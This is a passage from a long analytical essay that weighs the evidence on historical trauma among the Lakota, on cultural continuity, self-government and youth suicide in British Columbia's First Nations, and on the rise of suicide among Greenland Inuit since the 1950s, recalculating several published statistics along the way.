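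It seems likely that extreme fear can occasionally kill, especially someone with a weak heart, and that people who give up under terrible conditions die sooner than they otherwise would. The evidence that giving up can kill a healthy, well-fed person is much weaker. Suicide after the loss of a culture is easier to study, because officials record many of the deaths. None of the reports that Cannon and Leach collected could explain the population decline Rivers found on Simbo, because it came mostly from a fall in births.

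## The Lakota and the idea of historical trauma

Rivers thought that a people could die out from losing its customs. Maria Yellow Horse Brave Heart, a Lakota social worker, thought that the Lakota, who had survived, were still grieving for losses that went back more than a century, and that this grief caused much of the drinking, violence and suicide on their reservations. She introduced the term "historical trauma" for this grief in 1995, and many Native communities have since adopted the term. If she was right, the end of a way of life can keep harming people after everyone who remembered it has died.

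### Grief that could not end

The Lakota are the western Sioux, Sitting Bull's people. An 1851 treaty reserved a large territory for them, including the Black Hills, which they hold sacred, but Congress seized the hills after the Sioux and their allies defeated Custer. The army later mobilised because settlers were afraid of the Ghost Dance, a new religious movement. On 29 December 1890, cavalrymen were disarming a Lakota band near Wounded Knee Creek in South Dakota when a rifle went off. The soldiers fired cannon into the camp and killed between 150 and 400 people, most noncombatants, according to Gone (2026), in *Reparations for Indigenous Peoples in the USA and Canada*.

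The boarding schools caused harm over a longer period. By 1890 the government was enforcing attendance by jailing people and withholding rations. Staff beat children for speaking their own languages, and some children died at school. In *Indigenous Historical Trauma* (2023), Joseph Gone, a Harvard psychologist from the Aaniiih people of Montana, describes his great-grandfather's schooling. The boy was sent away at five and did not go home for ten years, by which time his mother and his other relatives were dead.

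Brave Heart developed her theory with the anthropologist Lemyra DeBruyn from 1988. *The American Indian Holocaust* (Brave Heart and DeBruyn, 1998) suggests that the people who lived through these events had something like post-traumatic stress disorder, and that their descendants inherited an unfinished grief. A Lakota family traditionally kept a dead person's spirit for about a year before releasing it, and others then wiped the mourners' tears. The government banned such ceremonies just when the Lakota had most to mourn. White Americans also thought Indians too stoic to grieve, and did not recognise grief for land, animals or a language.

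Brave Heart's theory differs from Lear's account of the Crow, in which the old brave deeds no longer made sense on the reservation. A Lakota family that held a forbidden mourning ceremony in 1891 would have known what it was doing and why. The theory is about people who know what they have lost but have had no accepted way to mourn it, which suggests that giving them one could help.

Brave Heart took another part of the theory from research on Holocaust survivors, which she came across during her clinical training in New York. Therapists had described survivors' children who had nightmares about events before their birth and felt they had to make up for their parents' suffering. Brave Heart and DeBruyn saw the same pattern in a 15-year-old Pueblo girl who had overdosed on aspirin. She said she couldn't burden her parents with her problems because they had suffered so much at boarding school.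 Much of the research on survivors' families described people in treatment, a weakness Brave Heart and DeBruyn partly acknowledge, so it tended to miss survivors' children who were doing well and had no reason to see a therapist.

In September 1992 Brave Heart tried the remedy on 45 people, mostly Lakota social service workers and community leaders, at a four-day gathering in the Black Hills. They watched films about Wounded Knee and the schools, drew diagrams of the traumas in their own lives, prayed, and finished with the ceremony of wiping the tears. Afterwards they reported less guilt and more joy. One man, who had ridden for five winters in memory of the dead of Wounded Knee, said that until that day "no one has ever wiped my tears". The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how much of the benefit came from addressing history and how much from four days of prayer and support.

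### Four claims in one

Gone sums up the theory as four claims. The injury is colonial, because it began with conquest and what followed. It is collective, because it happened to whole communities. It is cumulative, because each loss made the next harder to bear. The Aaniiih lost the bison around 1884, then land, then control of their affairs to government agents, then the right to practise their religion. The injury is also cross-generational, because ancestors pass it on to descendants.

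The last claim is the controversial one. Few historians would dispute that colonisation repeatedly injured whole peoples. But that could be true, and Lakota teenagers could be unhappy today, without anything having passed from one generation to the next. Each generation might instead have been hurt by the conditions it grew up in.

### How often people think about what they lost

In 2004 the sociologist Les Whitbeck and colleagues published the Historical Loss Scale, now the most widely used measure of historical trauma. They held discussions with elders on two reservations in the American Midwest and, according to the scale's summary, included only losses that came up at least twice. The scale lists 12, such as "the loss of our land", "the loss of our language", "the loss of our family ties because of boarding schools" and "loss of our people through early death". Respondents rate how often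 they think of each loss, from never to several times a day. On a companion scale, they rate how often these thoughts make them feel sad, angry, ashamed or other emotions.

The first people to complete the questionnaire were 143 parents on reservations in the Midwest and reserves in Ontario. Native Health News' *Measuring the Burden of Historical Trauma* reports that a third of them thought at least once a day about the loss of their language, nearly a quarter about broken treaties, and almost half about what alcohol had done to their people. Two-thirds thought at least weekly about children's loss of respect for elders. The parents thought about land somewhat less often, though three-quarters did so at least once a year.

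The losses that came to mind most often were therefore ongoing. A parent who thinks every day about alcohol may be thinking of a brother who drinks. *A psychometric analysis of the adapted historical loss scale* notes that Whitbeck's team later found that the 12 items did not measure a single thing. The mixture of old and present losses may be part of the reason. The team wrote that the losses were historical in the sense that "they originated long ago and have persisted". That description is a good one, but it makes a high score poor evidence that the distant past is what troubles people.

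Young people think about these losses too. Whitbeck and colleagues (2009) surveyed 459 children aged 11 to 13 in the same communities and found that they were about as likely as the women raising them to have such thoughts daily. Among 306 people on reservations in southern California, those under 30 scored much the same as those over 30. Such thoughts also seem to persist among people living in cities. Rodriguez Espinosa and Rosas (2022) surveyed 207 Indigenous adults in a Californian city, and 49 per cent of those with roots in the United States or Canada thought about one or more of the losses at least weekly.

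People with higher scores tend to have more symptoms of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress, more thoughts of suicide and more trouble with alcohol and drugs. *Spirituality, loneliness and mental health in Blackfeet American Indian adults* (2025) cites recent work that also links frequent thoughts of loss to less exercise and a higher risk of heart disease. But the depression may come first, since depressed people dwell on sad things. Whitbeck and colleagues found that thoughts of loss and depression were related but distinct, and that the link remained after they allowed for discrimination, family problems and recent bad events. This makes it unlikely that the scale only measures depression, but it doesn't show which came first. A later study, which followed 660 children over several years and linked thoughts of loss to anxiety, is better evidence on that question.

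*Historical trauma as a contributor to postpartum depression among Indigenous mothers* (2026) extends this work to new mothers. The same problem is severe here because the study had only 56 participants, 25 of whom had a mental health diagnosis. With so few people, it would be very hard to separate the effect of thinking about loss from the effect of already being ill.

### The children and grandchildren of the pupils

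Studies of residential schools, Canada's boarding schools for Indigenous children, avoid some of these problems by asking a factual question, whether a parent, grandparent or other older relative attended. *The Impact of Historical Trauma on Health Outcomes for Indigenous Populations* (Gone, Hartmann and colleagues, 2019) reviews 11 such studies, 10 of them Canadian. In the largest, of 14,280 Indigenous people living off reserve, those with a relative who had attended had twice the odds of having attempted suicide. The odds were 1.68 times as high in a study of 2,953 people and 1.44 times as high in a study of 5,277. If 10 in every 100 people without such a relative had attempted suicide, these ratios would mean that 14 to 18 in every 100 people with one had done so.

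These figures are more persuasive than a comparison between Indigenous people and everyone else, because both groups in each study come from colonised peoples. But the children of pupils often attended the schools themselves and may have been harmed there directly. Amy Bombay, Kimberly Matheson and Hymie Anisman addressed this in 2014 by studying First Nations people on reserves who had never attended. One of the three researchers reports on MDedge, a medical news site, that distress and suicidal thoughts increased with the number of earlier generations who had attended. Chance is unlikely to produce this pattern, but a confounder could, if the families that had several generations of children in the schools were also the poorest or the most closely policed.

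Other studies found little or nothing. *Residential schools and the effects on Indigenous health and well-being in Canada* lists a study of 11,362 Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, that found no significant link between a history of residential school and suicidal thoughts. The one American study, of 288 young people on a reservation, found no link between family attendance and suicidal thoughts or attempts. Nearly 39 per cent of the young people did not know whether anyone in their family had gone. Among those whose families talked about the schools, slightly more described the experience as positive than negative. The United States reformed its schools substantially in the 1930s, while Canada ran its schools without reform into the 1970s, so the worst experiences were probably further back for American families.

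### What the critics object to

Gone and colleagues screened 3,268 references and found 32 studies that tested whether historical trauma was related to some measure of health. Most reported a link, but the details often conflicted. Among 452 parents, alcohol abuse was linked to painful feelings about losses, but not to how often the parents thought about them. A study of 340 First Nations adults in Ontario found no link between historical trauma and marijuana use. Among 128 Native Hawaiian students, thoughts of loss were linked to more drug and alcohol use in those who felt discriminated against, but to less in those who did not.

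Researchers also scored the scale in different ways and tested it against many outcomes, so some links were likely to appear by chance. Gone and colleagues decided that they could draw no firm conclusion. That seems right for the scale, but a little harsh on the residential school studies, where several large samples show a link to suicide in the same direction.

*Rethinking Historical Trauma* (Kirmayer, Gone and Moses, 2014) raises a different objection, that the theory can distract from present poverty and injustice. The counties that contain the Lakota reservations are among the poorest in the United States, and the government spends 42 per cent as much per person on the Indian Health Service as it does on others whose health care it covers. In the Californian study, 94 per cent of people had themselves been through a life-threatening trauma. These conditions are enough to explain why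 people living in them become depressed, without reference to Wounded Knee.

This objection doesn't absolve the colonisers, because poverty on the reservations also has historical causes, as the lower incomes of the bison nations suggest. The dispute is over whether the past harms people today through psychological injury or through the poverty and bad institutions it left behind. The answer matters for policy, because psychological injury calls for healing, while poverty and bad institutions call for money, land and self-government.

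Critics also complain that the theory treats every Indigenous person as damaged, whether their ancestors survived a massacre or escaped one, and whether the massacre happened 135 or 335 years ago. Gone notices this focus on damage in his own writing. After describing addiction and murder in his family, he points out that he has left out the relatives who look after one another and the tribal college his people founded.

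The claims about biology are the weakest part of the case. Epigenetic marks are chemical tags that change a gene's activity without changing the gene itself, and some writers suggest that trauma leaves marks that children inherit. One participant in Brave Heart's training sessions similarly thought that grief must be genetic "because it's there and I never knew where it came from". *Association between gene methylation and experiences of historical trauma* (2023) compared one type of mark in Alaska Native people with their answers on the loss scale. But the scale records a living person's thoughts, and that person's smoking, diet and stress can also change the marks, so even a strong link would not show that anything came from an ancestor. To show inheritance, researchers would have to follow the marks through several generations and rule out that each generation had acquired them afresh.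 Human bodies also erase most such marks when they make eggs, sperm and embryos.

### What the defenders reply

Some of the criticism applies to a cruder theory than Brave Heart's. Her later review, *Historical trauma among Indigenous Peoples of the Americas* (2011), accepts that tribes and regions differ and that these differences may affect how people experience the harm. She has always included continuing oppression among its causes.

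The more important reply is that naming a cause lifts shame. A diagnosis of alcoholism or depression places the problem in the person. Gone thinks that seeing the problem as historical trauma, the result of something done to their people, can free patients from the self-blame that keeps them from seeking help. One participant in the training sessions told the group that "we blame ourselves for our loss of tradition", which suggests that the shame is real. The idea of historical trauma has also helped Native clinics justify offering sweat lodges and other ceremonies alongside ordinary treatment.

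It is less clear that the treatment works. In a recent pilot trial, Brave Heart and colleagues added material on historical trauma to group therapy for depression, but patients who received it improved no more than those who had the therapy alone. Their post-traumatic symptoms rose slightly, though possibly by chance, while the other group's fell. *Mental Health Interventions That Address Historical Trauma among Indigenous Peoples*, a review of five studies with 608 clients, found a marginal benefit, which in one study did not last. People may value an explanation that frees them from blame even if it doesn't cure their depression. But Gone also worries that an identity built around being a victim may not be good for anyone. Nobody has measured whether any such harm is larger than the benefit of being freed from blame.

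By 2023 he had come to doubt that research could ever separate the effects of the past from people's use of the past to explain present pain. He now treats historical trauma as moral rhetoric about health, and he prefers Brave Heart's earlier word, "grief," to "trauma" because grief is a normal response to loss. This may be too pessimistic. His own 2019 review suggested comparing families from the same tribe that did and did not live through a massacre, and studying people who don't know what happened to their ancestors. If descendants who have never heard of a massacre still do worse, stories about it can't be the reason. Researchers could probably identify many such families from school registers and agency records.

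### How a loss reaches the grandchildren

No one alive remembers Lakota life before the reservations. If its loss hurts children today, the harm must have been passed down to them, and the possible ways this happens are less mysterious than the phrase "intergenerational trauma" suggests.

Some of the best evidence concerns parenting. Children who grew up in boarding school dormitories had no parents to learn from, and some learned violence from the staff. One of Brave Heart's trainees, whose parents had been to boarding school, had been sexually abused and neglected at home and said, "there ain't no cavalry running around here! We're doing it to ourselves." In a Canadian study of 259 young Indigenous women, those with a parent who had attended such a school were more likely to have been sexually assaulted. A study of 507 children and their mothers found a similar pattern across generations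 after a different policy, the relocation of Native people to cities. Grandparents in families that had relocated were more likely to have had drinking problems. These were associated with difficulties in the mothers, which were in turn associated with depression and delinquency in the children. The order of events is clear enough, but families that agreed to move may already have been worse off.

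Poverty can pass from one generation to the next even if no one remembers the loss or feels anything about it. A family that lost its land in 1889 had less to leave its children, who had less to leave theirs. The evidence that dispossession has lasting effects in this way is strong, but we can learn little about grief from it.

Some of the trauma is also new rather than inherited, because a child taken from home in 2020 suffers the same kind of injury as one sent to a boarding school in the 1890s. After the worst years of the American boarding schools, officials kept taking Indigenous children from their homes and placing them with white families, through the Indian Adoption Project of 1958 to 1967 in the United States and the "Sixties Scoop" in Canada. *What's in Your Heart?* (2025), on a parenting programme developed with a tribe in the Pacific Northwest, regards today's high rates of child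 removal as an extension of these efforts. *Parent-Child Separations and Mental Health among First Nations and Métis Peoples* (2022) starts from the hypothesis that the descendants of boarding-school pupils are more likely to have been taken into care, and that being taken into care is associated with depression.

Gone's 2026 article gives a broader reason to think that harm can appear a generation after its cause. Governments in Alaska, Canada and Greenland moved the Inuit into permanent settlements at different times, and in each place an epidemic of suicide among the young followed about a generation later. Because the dates differed, a single worldwide change can't easily explain all the epidemics. But settlement changed so much at once that we can't tell from the timing which change did the harm.

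Stories also pass loss on to descendants, though hearing more of them isn't always worse. In a study of 498 Indigenous adults in Canada, those whose parents had talked a great deal about their bad experiences at school were the most depressed, but those whose parents had said nothing were somewhat more depressed than those whose parents had talked a little. In a smaller group of 134, hearing about a parent's schooldays from somebody else made no difference. The parents who were in the worst state may also have talked the most, so the talk itself may not have caused the depression. Therapists have found a sensible way to include ancestral loss in one treatment, in which patients place their memories along a lifeline that may contain only things they lived through themselves. *The cultural adaptation of Western trauma interventions for Indigenous peoples experiencing trauma* (2026) describes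 how Native patients add the day they first learned what had happened to their ancestors.

A people can also refuse to treat a loss as settled. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the United States had stolen the Black Hills and awarded the Lakota $105 million. They refused the money, which has since grown to more than $1 billion, because they want the land. Gone thinks that returning the land might do more for their health than anything else, though his evidence is mainly that young Cree in Ontario reported feeling better after summers on the land with their elders. On the Historical Loss Scale, a Lakota who thinks about the hills every day gets a high score for historical trauma. But the Lakota probably would not have kept refusing the money if they had stopped thinking about the hills.

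## Self-government and youth suicide in British Columbia's First Nations

Gone's suggestion that returning land might do more than anything else for Lakota health is hard to test on one people. British Columbia is a better place to look because it has nearly 200 bands, the often small communities that Canadian law treats as units of First Nations government. By the early 1990s, some bands ran their own schools and had long been claiming their old lands, while others had done neither. In *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations*, the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde (1998) compared youth suicide rates across these communities. Rates were lower where bands had more control over their own affairs. If that control was the reason, a people might protect its young without bringing back its old way of life.

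### Why people protect their future selves

Chandler and Lalonde began by asking why many people have moments when life seems not worth living but few act on them. They proposed that we look after our future selves because we believe they will be us. A 15-year-old may expect to be very different at 30 but still cares what happens to the 30-year-old. Someone who loses that sense of connection has less reason to protect their future self, and an ordinary setback can put them at risk of suicide.

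Chandler and Lalonde asked more than 200 ordinary young people why someone who changes a great deal is still the same person. Younger children pointed to something that stayed fixed, such as a name or fingerprints. Older teenagers talked about an underlying personality or soul, or explained how their past had made them who they were. Everyone had an answer, but adolescents outgrow one kind of answer before they are comfortable with the next. Chandler and Lalonde think these gaps help explain why suicide attempts peak in those years and why most young people who survive an attempt do not become suicidal adults.

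They also interviewed every patient admitted to a psychiatric hospital for adolescents over 18 months. They asked the patients to explain why Scrooge, in a comic-book version of *A Christmas Carol*, is the same man at the end of the story, and then why they themselves were the same people as before. Patients who weren't suicidal always gave an answer, though an immature one. All but two of the suicidal patients tried to answer and couldn't. The group was small, but by 1998 the researchers had tested about 50 suicidal adolescents, and 84 per cent had failed. The result fits the theory, although intending to die soon may itself make it hard to imagine a future self.

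The step from individuals to communities is more speculative. Chandler and Lalonde argue that a culture normally helps young people through these gaps by giving them responsibilities and a place in a shared future. In British Columbia, the government had criminalised First Nations' religions, forbidden their languages and taken away their right to bring up their own children. This left young people with much less help in working out who they were. Chandler and Lalonde therefore expected fewer suicides in communities with more cultural continuity, meaning a stronger hold on their own past and future. Their idea resembles Lear's claim that the Crow had nothing left from which to make a life story, but researchers can test theirs by comparing suicide rates across communities.

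### The first count

The province's coroners recorded 2,495 suicides between 1987 and 1992, a rate of 14.8 per 100,000 people a year. They judged 220 of the dead to be Native, a rate of 45.2 among Native people. Among people aged 15 to 24, the rate was 24.0 for the whole province and 108.4 for Native youth, who accounted for 97 deaths in a population of 17,902. Some later papers misreport these figures. *The Culture is Prevention Project* (Masotti, Dennem and colleagues, 2023) describes all 2,495 deaths as suicides of Native youth.

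These figures are less exact than they look. Coroners could not always tell who was Native, and they recorded unclear cases as accidents, which were much more common among First Nations people. The rates are also based on five years of deaths, but Chandler and Lalonde later described the period as six years. If it was six, every rate should be a sixth lower, though the relative differences between bands would not change.

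No official measure of cultural continuity existed, so they put together six markers from records that governments already kept:

- **Land claims:** the band had sought title to its traditional lands before a province-wide process began.
- **Self-government:** it had won a large measure of legal and economic independence.
- **Education:** most of its pupils went to a school that the band ran.
- **Health services:** it had some direct control over them, such as money for permanent staff.
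- **Cultural facilities:** it had at least one building or other facility set aside for cultural use.
- **Police and fire services:** it had substantial control over them, which for fire services mainly meant owning the equipment.

Youth suicide rates were lower where each marker was present:

| Marker | Yearly rate per 100,000 with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
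| Land claims | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Education | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Cultural facilities | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |

(The education figures are doubtful. They imply a rate 39 per cent lower in bands with their own schools, but the paper gives the reduction as 52 per cent.)

The youth suicide rate was 137.5 in bands with none of the markers. It tended to fall as the number of markers rose, and bands with all six had no youth suicides.

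Self-government stands out because bands with any of the other five markers still had a youth suicide rate about three to four times that of all young people in the province. Bands with no markers had a rate only about a quarter above the average for Native youth, so lacking all six did not by itself make a band's rate exceptional.

### How much of this is chance?

The study's most quoted result is that 111 of the 196 bands, or 57 per cent, had no youth suicides. Chandler and Lalonde took this as a sign that some communities were protecting their young people remarkably well. But bands are small, and most small communities have no suicides in a given five-year period even when their risk is high.

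If every band had the same risk, the Poisson formula puts the expected share of bands with no suicides at *e*^−*m*, where *m* is the average number of deaths per band and *e* is about 2.718. There were 97 deaths in 196 bands, an average of 0.49, which gives 61 per cent, or about 120 bands. Allowing for the bands' different sizes would raise that number further. The actual number was 111, or 57 per cent. Chance alone would therefore have left at least that many bands without a suicide, and we can't conclude from the 111 that any of them was safer than the rest.

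The highest rates are just as misleading. One band had a rate of 3,636.4 per 100,000, which two deaths in five years among 11 young people would produce. That is about 150 times the rate for all young people in the province, far below the "800 times the national average" in the paper. Chandler and Lalonde's later claim that over 90 per cent of these suicides occurred in under 10 per cent of the bands can't be right either. If 85 bands had at least one death each and there were 97 deaths in total, the tenth of bands with the most deaths had at most a third of them.

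But chance may not explain all of the variation. The bands belonged to 29 alliances called tribal councils, which averaged about 3.3 youth suicides each. If the councils had been equal in size and risk, we would expect one to have had no youth suicides, but six had none. Some councils were small, which accounts for part of the difference but perhaps not all of it.

The result for self-government is even harder to attribute to chance. Its rate of 18.2 is based on two deaths among 2,201 young people, so it is imprecise, and one more death would have raised it by half. But at the average rate for Native youth, these bands would have had about 12 deaths. Under the Poisson formula, the probability of two or fewer is less than one in a thousand. That figure is somewhat too low, because one suicide can lead to others, and clustered deaths vary more than the formula assumes.

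Some of the other markers don't pass this kind of test. Bands with cultural facilities had 62 per cent of the young people, so about 60 of the 97 deaths would be expected there by chance, and they had 55. The figures for police and fire services are almost identical. Chandler and Lalonde argued that they did not need to test such differences because they had counted every death in the province instead of taking a sample. But even in a complete count, a difference of five deaths over five years could easily happen by chance if the bands were equally safe.

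### The second count

Chandler and Lalonde repeated the study with deaths from 1993 to 2000. Their 2008 chapter, *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, reports that each of the six markers was again associated with lower suicide rates. So were two markers they added, a band council with a majority of women and local control of child and family services. Bands with all eight markers had no youth suicides.

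More than half of the bands again had no youth suicides, and these were generally the same bands as before. This is better evidence of real differences between bands than the earlier count of 111, since the same bands would not keep avoiding suicides by luck. The evidence would be stronger if the chapter gave a figure for how closely the two periods matched.

Chandler and Lalonde admitted that the markers were "after-the-fact" measures, built from whatever data existed, and measures chosen that way can fit the data by chance. In their second study, they applied the original six markers to new deaths, and the pattern held. But most of the communities were the same, so anything else that had made a band safer in 1990 was probably still protecting it in 1997.

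The researchers tested poverty, the obvious alternative explanation. They ranked the bands on a combination of measures such as unemployment, crowding and schooling, and this ranking accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in suicide between bands (a correlation of .11).

This is weaker evidence against poverty as a cause than it seems. Almost all the bands were poor, so the study could hardly compare poor communities with comfortable ones. Suicide rates in tiny communities also fluctuate so much that their correlation with anything will look small. The share of a band's children in care had a correlation of .18 with suicide, not much larger than the correlation for poverty, and Chandler and Lalonde treated it as a real finding. They also accepted that "wholesale economic reform" was "almost guaranteed to work" against suicide, but set it aside because they thought governments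 wouldn't do it. They can fairly claim only that differences in poverty among these bands don't explain much of the pattern.

In 2007 they added a more direct measure of culture, the use of Indigenous languages. Bourne (2015) quotes the linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann's summary of a British Columbia study, which found that youth suicide was more common where people could not hold a conversation in their own language. Zuckermann hoped that reviving Barngarla, an Aboriginal language of South Australia, would show whether regaining a language improves mental health. That would be a stronger test than comparing communities, because those that kept their language may also be the ones that boarding schools and settlers disrupted least.

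*Estimating the Impact of Indigenous Language Fluency on Holistic Wellness, Suicidal Thoughts* (Berry, 2022) examined the question in individuals, using a survey of First Nations adults in British Columbia and interviews with language learners. Berry concluded that Indigenous languages strengthen people's emotional, mental and spiritual wellness. Language could plausibly protect people in this way, but those who already feel well may be more likely to take up a difficult language.

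### Culture or control?

Only one of the six original markers, cultural facilities, is plainly about culture, and it had one of the weakest links with suicide. Self-government had by far the strongest. A band can have its own fire service, for example, even if none of its members know its traditional stories. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* similarly argues that the markers may partly measure administrative autonomy or self-determination.

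Chandler and Lalonde anticipated this. They wrote that governments had attacked these cultures so thoroughly that continuity had to include efforts to rebuild them by taking back control from officials. A band that runs its own school, for example, can decide to teach its own history. That is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the markers whether young people benefit from the history lessons or from living in a community that makes its own decisions. As it stands, the study is better evidence for the value of making decisions collectively than for that of keeping up traditions.

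Self-government is also hard to separate from the other markers. No band had self-government alone, and all but two of the self-governing bands also had the other five markers. The self-governing bands were almost the same group as the bands with all six markers, which had no youth suicides, so the results for the two groups are largely the same finding.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. A band that has just lost several teenagers to suicide may have no energy for years of negotiation with the government. Or self-government and low suicide rates could have a common cause. A community with trusted leaders and few family feuds might win self-government and also notice sooner when a young person is in trouble. Chandler and Lalonde allowed that some unknown "third thing" might be responsible, and *The RISC research project*, on injuries in the province's First Nations, describes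 the link they found as "not causal".

Governments might hand over child services most readily to communities with few children in care. Local control would then be a sign that a community was already doing well, rather than the cause. The researchers checked for this using data on children in care, and found that 1.1 per cent of children were in care in bands without suicides and 1.4 per cent in bands with them. The difference is small, but it is in the direction that would make local control look more protective than it is.

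A better test would follow the same bands before and after they gained self-government and compare them with bands still negotiating, which neither of the two counts did. If suicides fell only in the first group, and only after the change, luck and good leadership would be much less convincing explanations.

The study is some evidence against the simple account that colonisation or historical trauma leads directly to suicide. Every band in the province had been colonised, but some groups of bands, especially the self-governing ones, had much lower suicide rates than others. Colonisation may still explain why the average rate was so high, but it can't by itself explain these differences unless it was much harsher in some places than in others, which it may well have been.

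### Newer evidence from Australia

Research on Indigenous Australians partly supports the theory. Griffith University (2021) reports a study that compared youth suicide rates between areas. Communities with stronger cultural connections had rates 36 per cent lower among the areas with the fewest economic resources, and 47 per cent lower among areas where people experienced more discrimination. Greater use of Indigenous languages was associated with rates 26 per cent lower in remote regional areas and 34 per cent lower in the areas with the most discrimination. These measures reflect culture more directly than control of the fire service does. But the study compares places, as Chandler and Lalonde did, so it has the same difficulty showing cause and effect.

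A study of individuals found no such benefit. *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents* (Islam, Sharwood and colleagues, 2022) used a survey of 365 teenagers aged about 14, whose parents were asked how much the children valued their Indigenous identity. Of the 15 teenagers who had seriously considered suicide in the past year, 12 (80 per cent) had parents who said this identity was important to their child, compared with 69 per cent of the others. The pattern for self-harm was similar, and chance could easily have produced either difference.

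How well a family got along did seem to matter. More than half of the teenagers who had considered suicide came from families that got along poorly, compared with 18 per cent of those who had not.

With only 15 such teenagers, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of cultural identity. Parents may also misjudge what a 14-year-old values. And Chandler and Lalonde's claim was about whole communities, so it could be true even if the teenagers who cared most about their culture were no safer than others in their community. But the result counts against the simpler idea that feeling strongly Indigenous protects a young person.

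Masotti and colleagues surveyed 361 Native American adults in Californian cities and found that people with stronger ties to their culture were more hopeful, more satisfied with their lives and less depressed. But the link with hope was weak, accounting for about 4 per cent of the differences in hope between people, and the survey can't establish whether culture made people hopeful or hopeful people were more inclined to take part in it.

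### Using culture to prevent suicide

Chandler and Lalonde preferred their markers to measures of poverty partly because bands could change the markers themselves. They wanted communities with few suicides to share what they knew with communities that had many, without waiting for outside experts. The province's health officer based three of six major recommendations on their findings. Communities may have good reasons to want their own schools and clinics whether or not these prevent suicide. But much of the argument for sharing knowledge relies on the bands with no suicides, and many of those may have had none because they were small and lucky.

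Programmes that use culture to prevent suicide have since become common. Sjoblom, Ghidei and colleagues (2022), in *Centering Indigenous knowledge in suicide prevention*, reviewed 72 articles and reports and concluded that such programmes can have a substantial effect. That conclusion seems too confident, because only four of the studies were randomised trials, in which chance decides who joins the programme, and the reviewers aimed to map the field rather than grade the evidence.

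One encouraging example is a suicide prevention programme among the White Mountain Apache in Arizona, cited in *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* (Ormiston, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024). Suicide deaths and attempts both fell across the whole tribe between 2001 and 2012. Deaths are a more relevant measure than questionnaire scores because they are what such programmes are meant to prevent. But a fall in one community doesn't show what caused it. Communities also tend to start programmes after unusually bad years, and rates often fall after such years anyway.

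In their 1998 study, Chandler and Lalonde counted suicides in bands that already had certain powers and in bands that lacked them. They did not test an intervention, but Ormiston and colleagues also cite the study as if someone had tried involving young people in protest and advocacy and had seen suicide risk drop.

*Healing of the Canoe* (Perkins, Lee and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a programme for young people in tribes of the Pacific Northwest, where canoes are central to the culture. Tribal staff teach participants to cope with emotions, solve problems and get help for a friend who may be suicidal, and elders and others may tell them stories or teach them to carve a canoe. The evaluators compared 74 participants with 59 young people from two tribes that had planned the programme but not yet run it. On a six-point scale, participants' hope rose from 4.11 to 4.40, while the other group's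 fell from 4.35 to 4.22. Participants also did better than the other group on a measure of resilience, mainly because the other group's scores fell.

The comparison is weak. Participants answered the second survey right after a programme that lasted 38 days on average, when they were probably still enthusiastic about it. The other group waited almost 15 months for the second survey, long enough for a 13-year-old's outlook to change for many reasons, and more than half of them never answered it. The evaluators did not test whether the programme reduced suicide attempts, because too little time had passed.

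Participants' sense of connection to their culture grew no more than the comparison group's. On a four-point scale, it rose from 3.28 to 3.36 among participants and from 3.29 to 3.38 among young people who had no programme. If participants did become more hopeful, the coping skills, new friends or attention from adults may have helped them more than any stronger tie to their culture.

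## Money after the old life: Greenland and the Eastern Cherokee

Chandler and Lalonde thought wholesale economic reform would almost certainly reduce suicide among First Nations, but governments would never do it. Denmark did something similar in Greenland. From the 1950s it built housing and hospitals and brought in paid work, while hunting declined and officials closed some of the small settlements. Suicide had been very rare among Greenland's Inuit, but by the 1980s their rate was among the highest in the world. Things went better in North Carolina, where the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in the 1990s and paid every member a share of the profits. Children whose families escaped poverty soon got into less trouble.

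### Suicide in Greenland since 1950

People in Nunavut, the Inuit territory in northern Canada, disagree about how common suicide was before they settled in permanent communities. Hicks (2015), in *Statistical data on death by suicide by Nunavut Inuit, 1920 to 2014*, notes that some say Inuit never killed themselves before white people came, and others that suicide is part of their culture. Greenland's records come much closer to the first view. Bjerregaard and Larsen (2015), in *Time trend by region of suicides and suicidal thoughts among Greenland Inuit*, put the rate in the early twentieth century at 2 to 4 per 100,000 people a year. Seidler, Tolstrup and colleagues (2023), in *Time trends and geographical patterns in suicide among Greenland Inuit*, followed it from 1970 to 2018. Together, the two studies show this course:

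| Years | Suicides per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|
| 1924–33 | 3.5 |
| 1955–59 | 0 |
| 1960–64 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 28.7 |
| 1975–79 | 46.9 |
| 1980–84 | 100.0 |
| 1985–89 | 120.5 |
| 1990–94 | 101.6 |
| 2000–04 | 94.7 |
| 2010–14 | 88.2 |
| 2015–18 | 81.3 |

The jump from no suicides in the late 1950s to 23 in the next five years is suspiciously sudden, and doctors may have begun to record suicides more carefully. But better recording can't explain a further eightfold rise by the late 1980s.

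Young men are most at risk of suicide. Over the whole period from 1970, men aged 20 to 24 had a rate of 387. Youth suicide began to rise among people born in the 1950s and more than quadrupled among those born in the decades after. Older people were at much lower risk. Between 2000 and 2011, men over 55 had a rate of 74, against 416 for men in their early twenties. In Denmark, by contrast, middle-aged and older men have the highest rates.

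Greenlanders who had lived by the old standards were less likely to kill themselves than those who never had. This age pattern fits poorly with the idea that people despair because the standards they grew up with no longer apply. It fits better with Chandler and Lalonde's theory about young people who are still working out who they are.

The rate also varied by region. In Nuuk, the capital, it passed 150 in the 1980s but has been around 60 since the 2000s. In remote East Greenland it reached about 300 in the late 1990s and was still three times the national rate in 2015–18, though only about 3,000 people live there. In the west coast villages it started low and rose to the level of the towns.

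Nuuk is now one of the best places in Greenland, even though its people have presumably moved furthest from the hunting life. This suggests that losing that life is not the whole problem. Nuuk also has the most jobs and the best services, so prosperity seems to help once the old life has gone, but people who are doing well may also be more likely to move to the capital.

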